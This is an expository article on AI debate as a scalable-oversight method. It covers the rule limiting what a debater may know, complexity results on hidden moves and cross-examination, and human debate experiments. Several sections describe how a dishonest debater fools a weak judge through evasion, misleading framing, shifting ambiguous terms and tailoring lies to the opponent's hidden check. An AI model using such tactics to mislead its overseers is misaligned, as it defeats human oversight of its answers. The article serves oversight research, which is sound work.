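# Information constraints on debaters in AI debate

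## AI debate and the rule about what a debater may use

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict is the reward for both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since written several versions of its rules, called protocols. Some protocols impose an information constraint, which limits what a debater may know when it makes a statement. Typically, the statement may depend on what the judge has also seen, but not on the opponent's notes, plans or random draws.

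### Work that people cannot check

Debate is one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which Young (2026) describes in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* as supervising AI systems on tasks too complex for people to evaluate directly. Developers usually train a model to do what people want by having people rate its output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad.

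*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so a rating means little unless the rater has checked every passage, and nobody can pay experts to do that for each training example. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses a programming example. One debater writes a large set of changes to a program, and a second debater reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on some input. The first debater traces the function step by step, and the reviewer points to a single library call. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer objects that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version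 number.

In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts debate among the most promising candidates for scalable oversight, but considers every protocol so far insufficient in some way.

### The debate game

The 2018 debate game is zero-sum. Both debaters receive a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the transcript, which consists of the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.

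Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer thinks another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali.

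The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that debaters trained against each other will end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can, because a liar would keep losing.

They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm $H$ that reads a transcript and outputs yes or no. If one debater makes one statement $x$, the judge can settle questions $q$ of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning whether some statement passes the check. These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If an opponent replies with $y$, the form becomes $\exists x\,\forall y\,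 H(q,x,y)$. With enough alternating statements, the game reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that can be solved with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than NP.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob names a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether that number is prime.

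### What a proof about debate has to show

A theorem about debate needs a formal model of human judgment, but no one has a program that computes it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgment as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step without showing how it reached the answer. The oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings. Debaters and judge may both consult it. In practice, a debater does this by predicting, from its training, what a person would answer, while the judge needs a human rater to answer. The number of queries the judge makes therefore measures how much human labour a protocol needs. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues proves that, under certain assumptions, a constant number is enough, however long the disputed computation is.

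There is also a mathematical reason for having two debaters. The classical theorems that let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover no longer hold when the computation can call an arbitrary oracle, so the 2023 paper relies on competition between provers instead.

Real raters can give wrong answers, unlike the oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate assumption, meaning that people must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that reach them.

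Success requires completeness, meaning that a debater defending a correct answer can win, and soundness, meaning that a debater defending a wrong answer can be beaten. In the 2023 definition, one debater always argues for yes and the other for no. Whichever answer is true, the honest debater for that answer must win with probability above one half, by a fixed margin, against every possible opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. The honest debaters get only a realistic amount of computation.

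### The rule

Let $h$ be what the judge has seen at the moment when a debater has to make a claim, and let $s$ be the opponent's private information: a random draw, say, or a line of attack it has prepared and not yet used. The information constraint requires the claim to have the form

$$c = f(h).$$

However complex the function $f$ is, it gives the same claim for any two values of $s$ that both fit $h$. The debater has to choose a claim it can defend without knowing which value is the real one.

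We can put a price on this. Hold $h$ fixed, let $u(c,s)$ be the debater's chance of winning with claim $c$ when the private information is $s$, and take expectations over the values of $s$ compatible with $h$. A debater under the constraint can achieve at most $\max_c \mathbb{E}[u(c,s)]$. A debater who sees $s$ first can achieve $\mathbb{E}[\max_c u(c,s)]$. And always

$$\max_c \mathbb{E}[u(c,s)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_c u(c,s)\big].$$

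To see why, take any claim $c'$. For every $s$, $u(c',s)$ is at most $\max_c u(c,s)$, so its average over $s$ is at most the average of the maximum. This holds for every $c'$, including the best one. The difference between the two sides is the value of seeing $s$, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It is zero when the same claim is best for every $s$, and positive when the best claim changes with $s$.

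The rule is attractive because it keeps a debater from tailoring her answer to her opponent's preparation. Suppose Alice could read Bob's notes before naming a destination, and found that he had prepared a case against Bali and nothing against Alaska. She would name Alaska, whatever its merits. Without the notes, she needs a destination that stands up to anything Bob might have. The inequality holds for honest and dishonest debaters alike, so it doesn't prove the hope that true answers are mostly robust in this way while lies need tailoring to the opponent.

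A small experiment by Irving and colleagues gives some idea of how much tailoring can help a liar. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to an image classifier that acted as judge. When the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. When the liar won on any wrong guess by the judge, so that in effect it could pick its lie at the end, the honest side won 74.4%. With four pixels the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The committed liar lacked knowledge of how the game would go, not information its opponent was hiding, so the experiment is related to the rule but doesn't test it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, because a debater that chooses after seeing the information can pick the best option for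 each situation, instead of the single option that does best on average.

### A hidden bit

The smallest case uses a single bit. The opponent tosses a fair coin, writes $s = 0$ or $s = 1$ on a note, and hides it. The debater names a bit $c$. The opponent then opens the note in front of the judge, and the debater wins if $c = s$.

A debater who has seen the note wins every time, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_c u(c,s)] = 1$. A debater who hasn't seen it wins half the time with $c=0$ and half the time with $c=1$, so $\max_c \mathbb{E}[u(c,s)] = 1/2$. A coin of its own won't help. If it names 1 with probability $q$, it wins with probability $q/2 + (1-q)/2$, which is one half again. Seeing the bit is worth exactly the other half. (The opening of the note can't be left out. As Irving and colleagues remark, there is no useful debate over heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.)

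The constraint has also changed what the debater is defending. With the note in view, it has to make good the claim that for each bit some answer works:

$$\forall s\,\exists c:\; c = s.$$

That is true. Without the note it needs one answer that works for both bits:

$$\exists c\,\forall s:\; c = s.$$

That is false, and no skill in argument will make it true.

The formulas for the 2018 game depend on this ordering. In $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2$, the third statement can depend on the second because everyone can read the second. If the debater who has to answer $x_1$ cannot see it, the same $x_2$ must work for every value of $x_1$, so its quantifier moves left and the formula becomes $\exists x_0\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_1$. Hiding a message can therefore change which questions a debate can settle.

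The rule is a safeguard in the primes example, though it looks like a handicap in the hidden-bit game. Suppose the range is short enough for the judge to count the primes in either half. Alice's total is false, and she has put the error in one of the two halves. Bob can't tell which, so he tosses a coin to decide which half the judge should count. He catches her half the time if she has to state her numbers without seeing the coin. If she sees it first, she can put the error in the half that won't be checked, and he never catches her. Seeing the coin is worth one half to Alice, the same as the value of seeing the bit in the earlier game, but here the advantage goes to a dishonest debater.

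### Two readings of the rule, and a different restriction

Read strictly, the rule lets a statement depend on the transcript and nothing else. The usual formal definition is looser. In the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues a debater's strategy is a function, and the first debater's $i$-th message is

$$a_i = A(x, a_1, b_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, b_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the question and the other entries are earlier messages from both sides. The second debater's messages have the same form. The 2023 paper has essentially this definition too, with access to the oracle added.

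The usual definition lets a debater use parts of the question that the judge has not read, and the strict rule forbids it. The two agree about the question's contents if the judge has read all of it, but often the judge has not. Irving and colleagues allow for questions that include a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky or the entire internet, from which the debaters reveal small pieces. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge's running time should ideally grow more slowly than the question, which leaves no time to read it all. The strict rule would be absurd in the digit experiment, since an honest debater would have to name the same digit whatever the picture showed. It does much less harm to debaters whose advantage is thinking better than the judge, because all of that thinking can go into $f$.

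Neither reading allows the opponent's notes as an input, but $f$ itself can still encode knowledge of the opponent. A debater trained against the same opponent for long enough will have a good idea of how that opponent plays, though it can't know the result of a coin tossed during the current debate. The theorems differ in how much they rely on such knowledge. In the 2023 paper, completeness and soundness both mean that one strategy works against every opponent. Completeness means the same in the 2025 paper, but soundness means only that for every strategy of the first debater, some strategy beats it. The proof constructs that winning strategy by playing the first debater repeatedly against itself, which is possible only once the first debater's strategy is fixed.

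Experiments far more often limit what the judge sees, but such limits do not stop a debater from reading its opponent's notes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls it "information asymmetric" debate when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the original paper, explains that debaters who know more can stand in for debaters cleverer than people when those are not available. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats an earlier caution that the gap between debaters and judge should ideally come from several different capabilities, not from withheld information alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) varies the judge's view more finely, from the problem alone, to a first answer with or without a critic's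 opening verdict, to the full exchange.

The order of turns restricts what each debater can see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), turns can be sequential, so that the second debater reads the first one's argument before replying, or simultaneous, so that both write from the transcript of earlier rounds and neither sees the other's new argument until the round ends. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous turns in 2018 to remove any advantage of going first or second, but warned that they might make the game noisier or harder to learn.

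The rule seems to have no established name and no single author. Papers introduce it through the list of inputs to a strategy function, usually without comment. Some formal work comes close to it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists, as a possible extension of its model, debaters who observe the world imperfectly. That restricts what they know about the subject but doesn't specify what they know about each other. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) includes games in which neither debater can see which moves the other has available. The judge can announce a random ranking of all the moves and favour whoever plays the higher-ranked one. Each debater's best strategy is then to play its highest-ranked available move, which requires no knowledge of its opponent. The paper's bound on the judge's errors is weaker in this case than when the available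 moves are common knowledge. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies provers who hold confidential data that the verifier never receives, so their messages depend on more than the question and the transcript.

However, Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numerical states of the network, from earlier steps of the debate. They argued that this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, even if not to refute. Irving still held something like this view in 2025. In the comments under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a reader asked what happens when the first debater, A, knows where the flaw is and the second, B, doesn't. Irving answered that if B can attend to A's thoughts or context, and the two are similar models, A shouldn't be able to hide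 things from B. He added that the approach needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" invariant.

Whether this kind of access helps reveal the truth depends on who gets it. In the prime-counting example, Bob may learn which half Alice falsified by reading her activations, provided she knows it herself. But if Alice can read Bob's activations after he tosses his coin, she learns which half he will check.

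## Proofs about debates with hidden messages

Complexity theorists have asked since the late 1970s which problems a debate can settle when one side cannot see everything the other side writes. They express their answers as complexity classes. PSPACE holds the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, meaning that the memory stays below some fixed power of $n$ for a question of $n$ symbols. EXPTIME holds the problems it can solve in exponential time. NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, holds the problems for which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof can be exponentially long, perhaps $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) symbols for a question of 100 symbols.

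PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME, which is contained in NEXP. Most theorists believe that both containments are strict, but nobody has proved either one.

### Debates in which everyone sees everything

If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and both debaters have unlimited computing power and read every message, debates settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

These debates can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can find out who wins by trying every statement and every reply in turn. It only needs to store the line of debate it is exploring, which is no longer than the transcript.

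The proof that they reach all of PSPACE uses a machine with $m$ bits of memory. The memory has only $2^m$ possible contents, so if the machine halts, it does so within about $2^m$ steps. Alice claims that the machine ends with yes, and writes down the contents of its memory halfway through the run. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice writes down the contents halfway through that half, and they continue until a single step is left for the judge to check. If Alice's answer is false, at least one of the halves contains an error whatever she writes, so Bob always has a half to dispute. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory may run for $2^{1000}$ steps, but the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, with 1,000 bits from Alice and one bit from Bob in each.

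Alice chooses each midpoint after seeing all of Bob's earlier choices, so "there exists" and "for all" alternate as they do in the formulas for the 2018 game. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer built this pattern into a theoretical computer in *Alternation* (1981). At some points their alternating machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and at others only if all of them do. They proved that this machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary one can solve with polynomial memory. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz show in *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (2014) that alternating machines have the same power as debates before a judge who tosses no coins, whatever the limit on time or memory.

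The judge doesn't need to read the whole transcript either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough. Alice simulates the judge's computation, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The paper calls this cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater.

### Hiding moves from one side

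Reif changed the alternating machine so that one player has memory the other can't see, in *Universal games of incomplete information* (1979) and *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984). Demirci and colleagues restate this as a debate in which a prover argues for yes and a refuter argues for no. The refuter writes some symbols in public and others in private. The judge reads both, but the prover sees a blank in place of each private symbol. Demirci and colleagues compare the prover to a deaf debater who learns what her opponent has said only when the opponent writes it on a board.

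The prover is subject to the information constraint $c=f(h)$, where $h$ is the public messages. The refuter is not under this constraint and sees everything.

A debate has complete information if the refuter hides nothing, partial information if it may hide some messages, and zero information if it has to hide all of them. For judges who toss no coins, the theorems that Demirci and colleagues collect from Reif, from Peterson and Reif, and from Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer give these classes:

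| Limit on the judge | Complete information | Partial information | Zero information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time | PSPACE | PSPACE | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Logarithmic memory, any time | P (polynomial time) | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Polynomial memory, any time | EXPTIME | Doubly exponential time | Exponential memory |

The polynomial-time judge matters most for AI debate, because people can't read an exponentially long transcript. For that judge, hiding messages from the prover adds no computational power. Hiding a move shifts its "for all" to the end of the formula, as with the hidden message in the 2018 game, so the refuter can instead make the move openly at the end. Waiting gives the refuter no advantage, because a winning strategy for the prover must beat every possible hidden move anyway. The new debate is as long as the old one and has no hidden messages,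 so it stays within PSPACE.

If the refuter hides all its messages, the prover can't respond to them, so the debate reduces to one long statement by the prover followed by one long reply, $\exists x\,\forall y$. Problems of this form make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies inside PSPACE and is probably much smaller. Complete secrecy therefore loses most of what a time-limited judge gains from a long debate.

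The other judges have limited memory but unlimited time. Their debates can run for far longer than they can remember, so the hidden moves can't be postponed until the end. With $s$ bits of memory there are roughly $2^s$ positions, and if everyone can see the current position, a computer can work backwards and label each one as won or lost. A prover who can't see the hidden part doesn't know which position the debate has reached, so it needs a reply that works for every position compatible with what it has seen. The computer then has to label sets of positions, and there are about $2^{2^s}$ of those. Reif showed that this increase is unavoidable for two players, because some games are as hard as any problem in doubly exponential time.

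Secrecy can also protect a check, as Bob's coin did in the prime-counting example. Demirci and colleagues prove that a judge with a tiny, fixed memory and a coin can decide every problem in PSPACE through a zero-information debate. The prover repeatedly writes out a computation that it claims ends in yes. The refuter privately marks the same place in two consecutive states of the machine, where it claims the prover broke the machine's rules. The judge compares only the marked symbols.

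The judge can't count, so the refuter might cheat by marking two places that don't correspond. To guard against this, the judge tosses coins as it reads the symbols, with odds that make mismatched marks at least $2^{l-1}$ times more likely to lead to acceptance than to rejection, where the designer can make $l$ as large as desired. The protocol fails if the prover can see the marks, because the prover can then write a correct step wherever the refuter has announced an error.

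The refuter has to place its first mark before the prover has made the mistake. Demirci and colleagues point out that their definition allows this. It requires only that for every strategy of a cheating prover, some sequence of refuter messages succeeds, and a prover who sees nothing will write the same text in every debate. The prover in the theorem therefore gets no information, but a winning refuter has to play as if it knew the prover's entire plan.

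### Teams, and judges who ask questions

The picture changes again if several players on the same side see different things. Peterson and Reif introduced machines for such games in *Multiple-person alternation* (1979). Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, state the information constraint for any number of players. Let $\mathrm{vis}_i(\pi)$ be the part of the play $\pi$ that player $i$ can see. A strategy $\sigma$ is allowed only if

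$$\mathrm{vis}_i(\pi)=\mathrm{vis}_i(\pi') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{vis}_i(\sigma(\pi))=\mathrm{vis}_i(\sigma(\pi')),$$

so that two plays which look the same to the player get moves which look the same.

If the members of a team can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next, the game is solvable in principle. However, *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* finds that each further group with its own view adds another exponential to the difficulty. Without such a ranking, three players and a fixed amount of memory are enough to make the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always tell who wins. *Constraint Logic* points out that a finite board does not make games much weaker in the way that finite memory does ordinary computers. These results have little direct bearing on AI debate because they depend on games with no limit on their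 length, but they do show that having two players with different views is very different from having one player who sees less.

The judges so far have been silent, but Feige and Kilian (1997) studied "refereed games", in which the judge questions two competing provers over separate private channels. They proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in EXPTIME this way. Such a judge can ask a prover something that its opponent doesn't know about, which is impossible if the judge only reads a shared transcript. Demirci and colleagues kept their judge silent because a judge that can speak is so much more powerful. With private channels to competing provers, even a judge with a fixed amount of memory can confirm the yes answers to any problem whose yes answers some computer program could eventually confirm.

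### Questioning copies that cannot hear each other

An ordinary debate before a time-limited judge can only settle problems in PSPACE, because everything the debaters discuss has to fit into the transcript. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI report on debates between people, describes how the PSPACE protocol fails on a computation that takes $2^n$ steps and uses more memory than the judge could ever read. Suppose Alice claims a false result. The protocol requires her to write down the contents of the memory at the midpoint, but here she can only describe them briefly, and a brief description may fit exponentially many different contents. Whichever half of the computation Bob disputes, Alice can say she meant contents that make that half correct.

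The proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob may question copies of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. Each copy knows the debate up to that point and the one question Bob asks it, but not what Alice said later or what Bob asked the other copies.

A small graph colouring shows why this helps. Three points are each joined to the other two by a line. Alice falsely claims that she can colour each point red or blue so that no line has the same colour at both ends. Bob may pick one line and ask for the colours of its ends. If he asks a single Alice, she can say red for one end and blue for the other, whichever line he picked, and he won't detect the false claim. If he asks two copies of Alice about one end each, neither copy can adapt its answer to the point the other was asked about. Each point's colour is then fixed, so two of the three points must share a colour, and Bob can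 expose the false claim by asking about those two.

In terms of quantifiers, a single Alice has to defend

$$\forall (u,v)\,\exists a,b:\; a\neq b,$$

which is trivially true. Her copies have to defend

$$\exists c\,\forall (u,v):\; c(u)\neq c(v),$$

where $c$ is a colouring of the whole graph and $(u,v)$ runs over its lines. Nobody writes $c$ down, but Alice is stuck with it. The trick of moving hidden messages to the end doesn't work here. One answer must depend on $u$ but not on $v$, and the other on $v$ but not on $u$. In a single sequence of open moves, whoever answers last would have seen both.

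Now let the graph have $2^n$ points, each with a name of $n$ bits, and let a short program compute which points are joined. Deciding whether three colours are enough for such a graph is complete for NEXP, meaning that every other problem in NEXP can be translated into it. If a valid colouring exists, every copy of Alice works out the alphabetically first one and answers from it, so no pair of questions can expose a conflict. If none exists, then whatever colouring the copies follow, some line has the same colour at both ends. Bob finds it and asks two copies about its ends. The judge reads two names and two colours, and runs the program to confirm that the points are joined.

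The copies might try to avoid being caught by tossing coins after Bob has separated them. Bob therefore works out the colour the copies are most likely to give for each point. These colours also form a colouring, so some line has the same most likely colour at both ends. With three colours, each copy gives that colour with probability at least $1/3$, so the two answers match with probability at least $1/9$. Bob asks forty fresh pairs of copies about that line, and the chance that no pair matches is at most $(8/9)^{40}$, which is less than one per cent.

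Barnes and colleagues apply the same idea to the long computation. Bob can ask copies from the start of the debate for any bit of the memory at any time step. Their answers can't depend on which half of the computation he disputes later. Suppose that for every bit, the copies give one answer more than half the time. The majority answers then form a complete table of the computation, far too large for anyone to write out. Because Alice's result is false, the table contains a wrong step. Bob disputes the half that contains it, then the half of that half that contains it, and so on until only one step is left, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

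Alice must now state those bits. If she states them as they appear in the table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks fresh copies about it until one gives the table's answer, then shows the judge the contradiction. The only bits this argument doesn't cover are those on which the copies split exactly evenly. Those don't help Alice either, because ten copies asked about such a bit will contradict one another about 99.8% of the time.

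The machine in this example follows fixed rules, so the example alone covers only EXPTIME. The proof extends to NEXP by letting the machine guess and having the debater for yes also fix its guesses in the same invisible table. The colouring in the earlier example was such a guess.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund had already proved in 1991 that a verifier can decide any problem in NEXP by questioning two cooperating provers who can't communicate. But their proof translates the computation into polynomials, which nobody can do for a human judge's opinions. With cross-examination, the judge only has to check one small step, and the argument still works if checking that step requires human judgment.

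### What the proofs take for granted

Bob needs a great deal of information to win. In the colouring example, he knows which colours Alice's copies will give to $2^n$ points and can search them all for a bad line. Barnes and colleagues assume that each debater knows everything the other knows because they are copies of each other. This is a weak reason, because two copies of a model can think about different things, and the one that built a false argument may know details of it that the other never worked out. Alice's copies could also all carry the same secret colouring, chosen at random before the copying. If Bob can't discover it, and removing any single line would make the graph colourable, the one bad line could be any of an astronomical number. The theorem therefore assumes strict ignorance for Alice's copies and almost complete knowledge for Bob. Even then, Bob needs enormous computing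 power to find the flaw, and Barnes and colleagues worried that realistic debaters would lose track of arguments this long.

"Optimal play" is also hard to define. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with copies has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides chose, at least one side would want to switch. Alice wants to be unpredictable to Bob, but her copies have to agree with one another without a secret channel.

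The three-point graph confirms the suspicion. Suppose Bob questions one pair of copies. For each point $i$, let $q_i$ be the probability that its copy answers red minus the probability that it answers blue. The ends of the line joining $i$ and $j$ match with probability $(1+q_iq_j)/2$. Among any three numbers, at least two don't have opposite signs, so if Bob knows Alice's strategy, he can choose a line whose ends match with probability at least $1/2$. If Alice knows Bob's strategy instead, she can find a line that he picks with probability at most $1/3$ and colour the points so that only the ends of that line match. Bob then catches her with probability at most $1/3$. These two probabilities would have to be equal in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so this game has no equilibrium.

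In the NEXP proof, Bob responds to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. In training, both debaters would keep changing their strategies, and the second figure can get much worse for Bob on larger graphs. If a graph has $M$ lines and, like the triangle, becomes colourable when any single line is removed, Alice can put the only clash on the line Bob picks least often. This lowers his chance of catching it with one pair of copies to $1/M$ or less. Barnes and colleagues expected that the conflicting incentives might make training unstable.

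The copies must be well isolated, but not perfectly. If one pair of copies in ten can coordinate, independently of the other pairs, Bob only has to question a few more pairs. If every pair can coordinate, the copies behave like a single Alice, who can defend any graph.

People also disagree more generally about how useful such theorems are for training models. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, gives the usual criterion, which is that a training proposal reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. A commenter objected that physical machines presumably can't solve problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If so, people couldn't build an optimal model, and a safety argument about optimal models wouldn't apply to any model they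 could build. Another commenter replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, just as an engineer may trust a learning algorithm more if there is a proof that it converges given unlimited data and computing power.

That reply is a good reason to prefer a protocol with such a proof, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the theorems don't establish how a slightly suboptimal debater will behave, and cross-examination may have no equilibrium for training to approach. According to AISI, it is an open problem whether cross-examination, or other techniques from proofs with several provers, can be added to a newer protocol designed for debaters with limited computing power.

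## Debates between people, and the questioning of isolated copies

Cross-examination came out of debates between people. In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, ran debates in which people who understood a question argued about it in front of people who didn't. To explain why they studied people, they give the example of a physicist whose pay depends on how good her answers look to a layperson. She has little reason to work hard or to be right, and a developer who trains a strong model on human ratings creates the same incentive. Rules that make experts honest before a lay judge might also work for models, and if nobody can find such rules for people, it will probably be hard to find them for models.

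### The 2019 experiments

One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. (It stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the melted ice weighs what the ice weighed, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

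The team had trouble finding good questions. They wanted puzzles that attentive judges often get wrong, that debaters can get right by understanding them, and that no single argument settles. A question about slinkies did not meet the second criterion, because videos showed what the toy does but nobody on the team could explain why. Several other questions seemed suitable until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer.

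At first the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The plan was to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The easier baseline was judges' accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either the right or the wrong answer. The second baseline resembles consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

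The team dropped this plan because the workers rushed. It then found better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then stopped trying to measure small improvements over a baseline. Instead, it aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes, a target it could check quickly.

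Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figure to compare with that target and don't compare debates with and without cross-examination. While playing, mostly among themselves, they noticed that free text failed, structured formats ran into ambiguity, and cross-examination seemed to help in several examples. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because a few debates that went well can't rule out a dishonest tactic that keeps working, and one such tactic is enough to beat a set of rules.

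### Evasion and framing

The argument for debate assumes that the honest debater can steer the discussion to the weak point in the other side's case. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater often prevented this. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater understood the question but, to avoid answering it, asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

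A dishonest debater could also exploit framing by breaking the question down in a misleading way and then making only true statements within that breakdown. If he presented it well, the honest debater spent her time attacking his case and never built her own. She seemed to do worse in this position than he did when he spent his time attacking her case.

The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters write an argument at the same time, making two to four claims for their position in at most 250 characters. Each then writes objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. The debater who wrote the argument may concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. If any objections are challenged, the next round is only about one of them. The rules don't specify who chooses it, so the team let the dishonest debater choose,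 to make the test harder. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate has reached its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round, and the winner of that round wins the debate.

This partly prevents both tactics. Each side builds a case and attacks the other's, neither moves first, and a debater can't change the subject once a round is about a single claim. But a claim of a few dozen words often has more than one meaning.

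### Ambiguity

A sample debate in the 2019 work depends on the ambiguity of the word "between". Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports her total by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. She hasn't specified whether 5 belongs to the first range, the second, both or neither.

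| Where 5 belongs | Three primes in the first range | Two primes in the second range | The ranges cover every number once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ranges | True | True | False |
| First range only | True | False | True |
| Second range only | False | True | True |
| Neither range | False | False | False |

Every row contains at least one "false", so no reading makes Alice's argument sound. But every column contains a "true". If Bob attacks the first count, Alice says 5 belongs to the first range. If he attacks the second count, she says 5 belongs to the second range. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she says it belongs to only one of them. As in the hidden-bit game, she can answer each attack because she knows which target Bob has chosen, but no single answer holds against all of them.

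A copy of Alice taken when she wrote the two claims can't know that choice. If Bob asks the copy where 5 belongs, it has to settle on one row of the table, and Bob then attacks a part that is false in that row. In the sample debate, the dishonest debater answers that the second range covers numbers above 5, up to and including 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the second count is wrong and the honest debater wins.

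Bob could have asked Alice herself, but only before attacking anything. Open questions stop working when an exact definition takes more text than the judge can read, as with the computation whose memory Alice could describe only briefly. The judge cannot simply punish vagueness, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be vague.

In a messier case from the physics debates, a debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water in the tub spills over. "The iceberg" may mean the ice alone, or the ice together with the air inside it. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement increases, and it doesn't. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent denied that the displacement increases, then the whole object when the opponent denied that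 the water spills over. According to Barnes and colleagues, "displacement" had several further readings, including one by volume and one by weight. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge, but this worked only sometimes. Floating ice is fairly easy to picture, so the team expected worse trouble with less familiar subjects.

With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of her opponent which meaning he intended. If the copy says the ice alone, she accepts that the ice's displacement increases but denies that this makes the water spill over. If it says the ice and the air, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy rejects both meanings, she rephrases the question. If it keeps dodging, she can show the judge that it refused to answer.

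### The rules of cross-examination

A debater may cross-examine instead of making an argument. She picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, taken just after they finished writing it. The question and the answer can each be at most 200 characters, and both go into the transcript with a note of who is answering.

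The debater can ask her question a moderate number of times, say ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge reads only that exchange, so the questioning takes hardly any of the judge's time. Asking repeatedly also exposes copies that answer at random, as in the colouring example.

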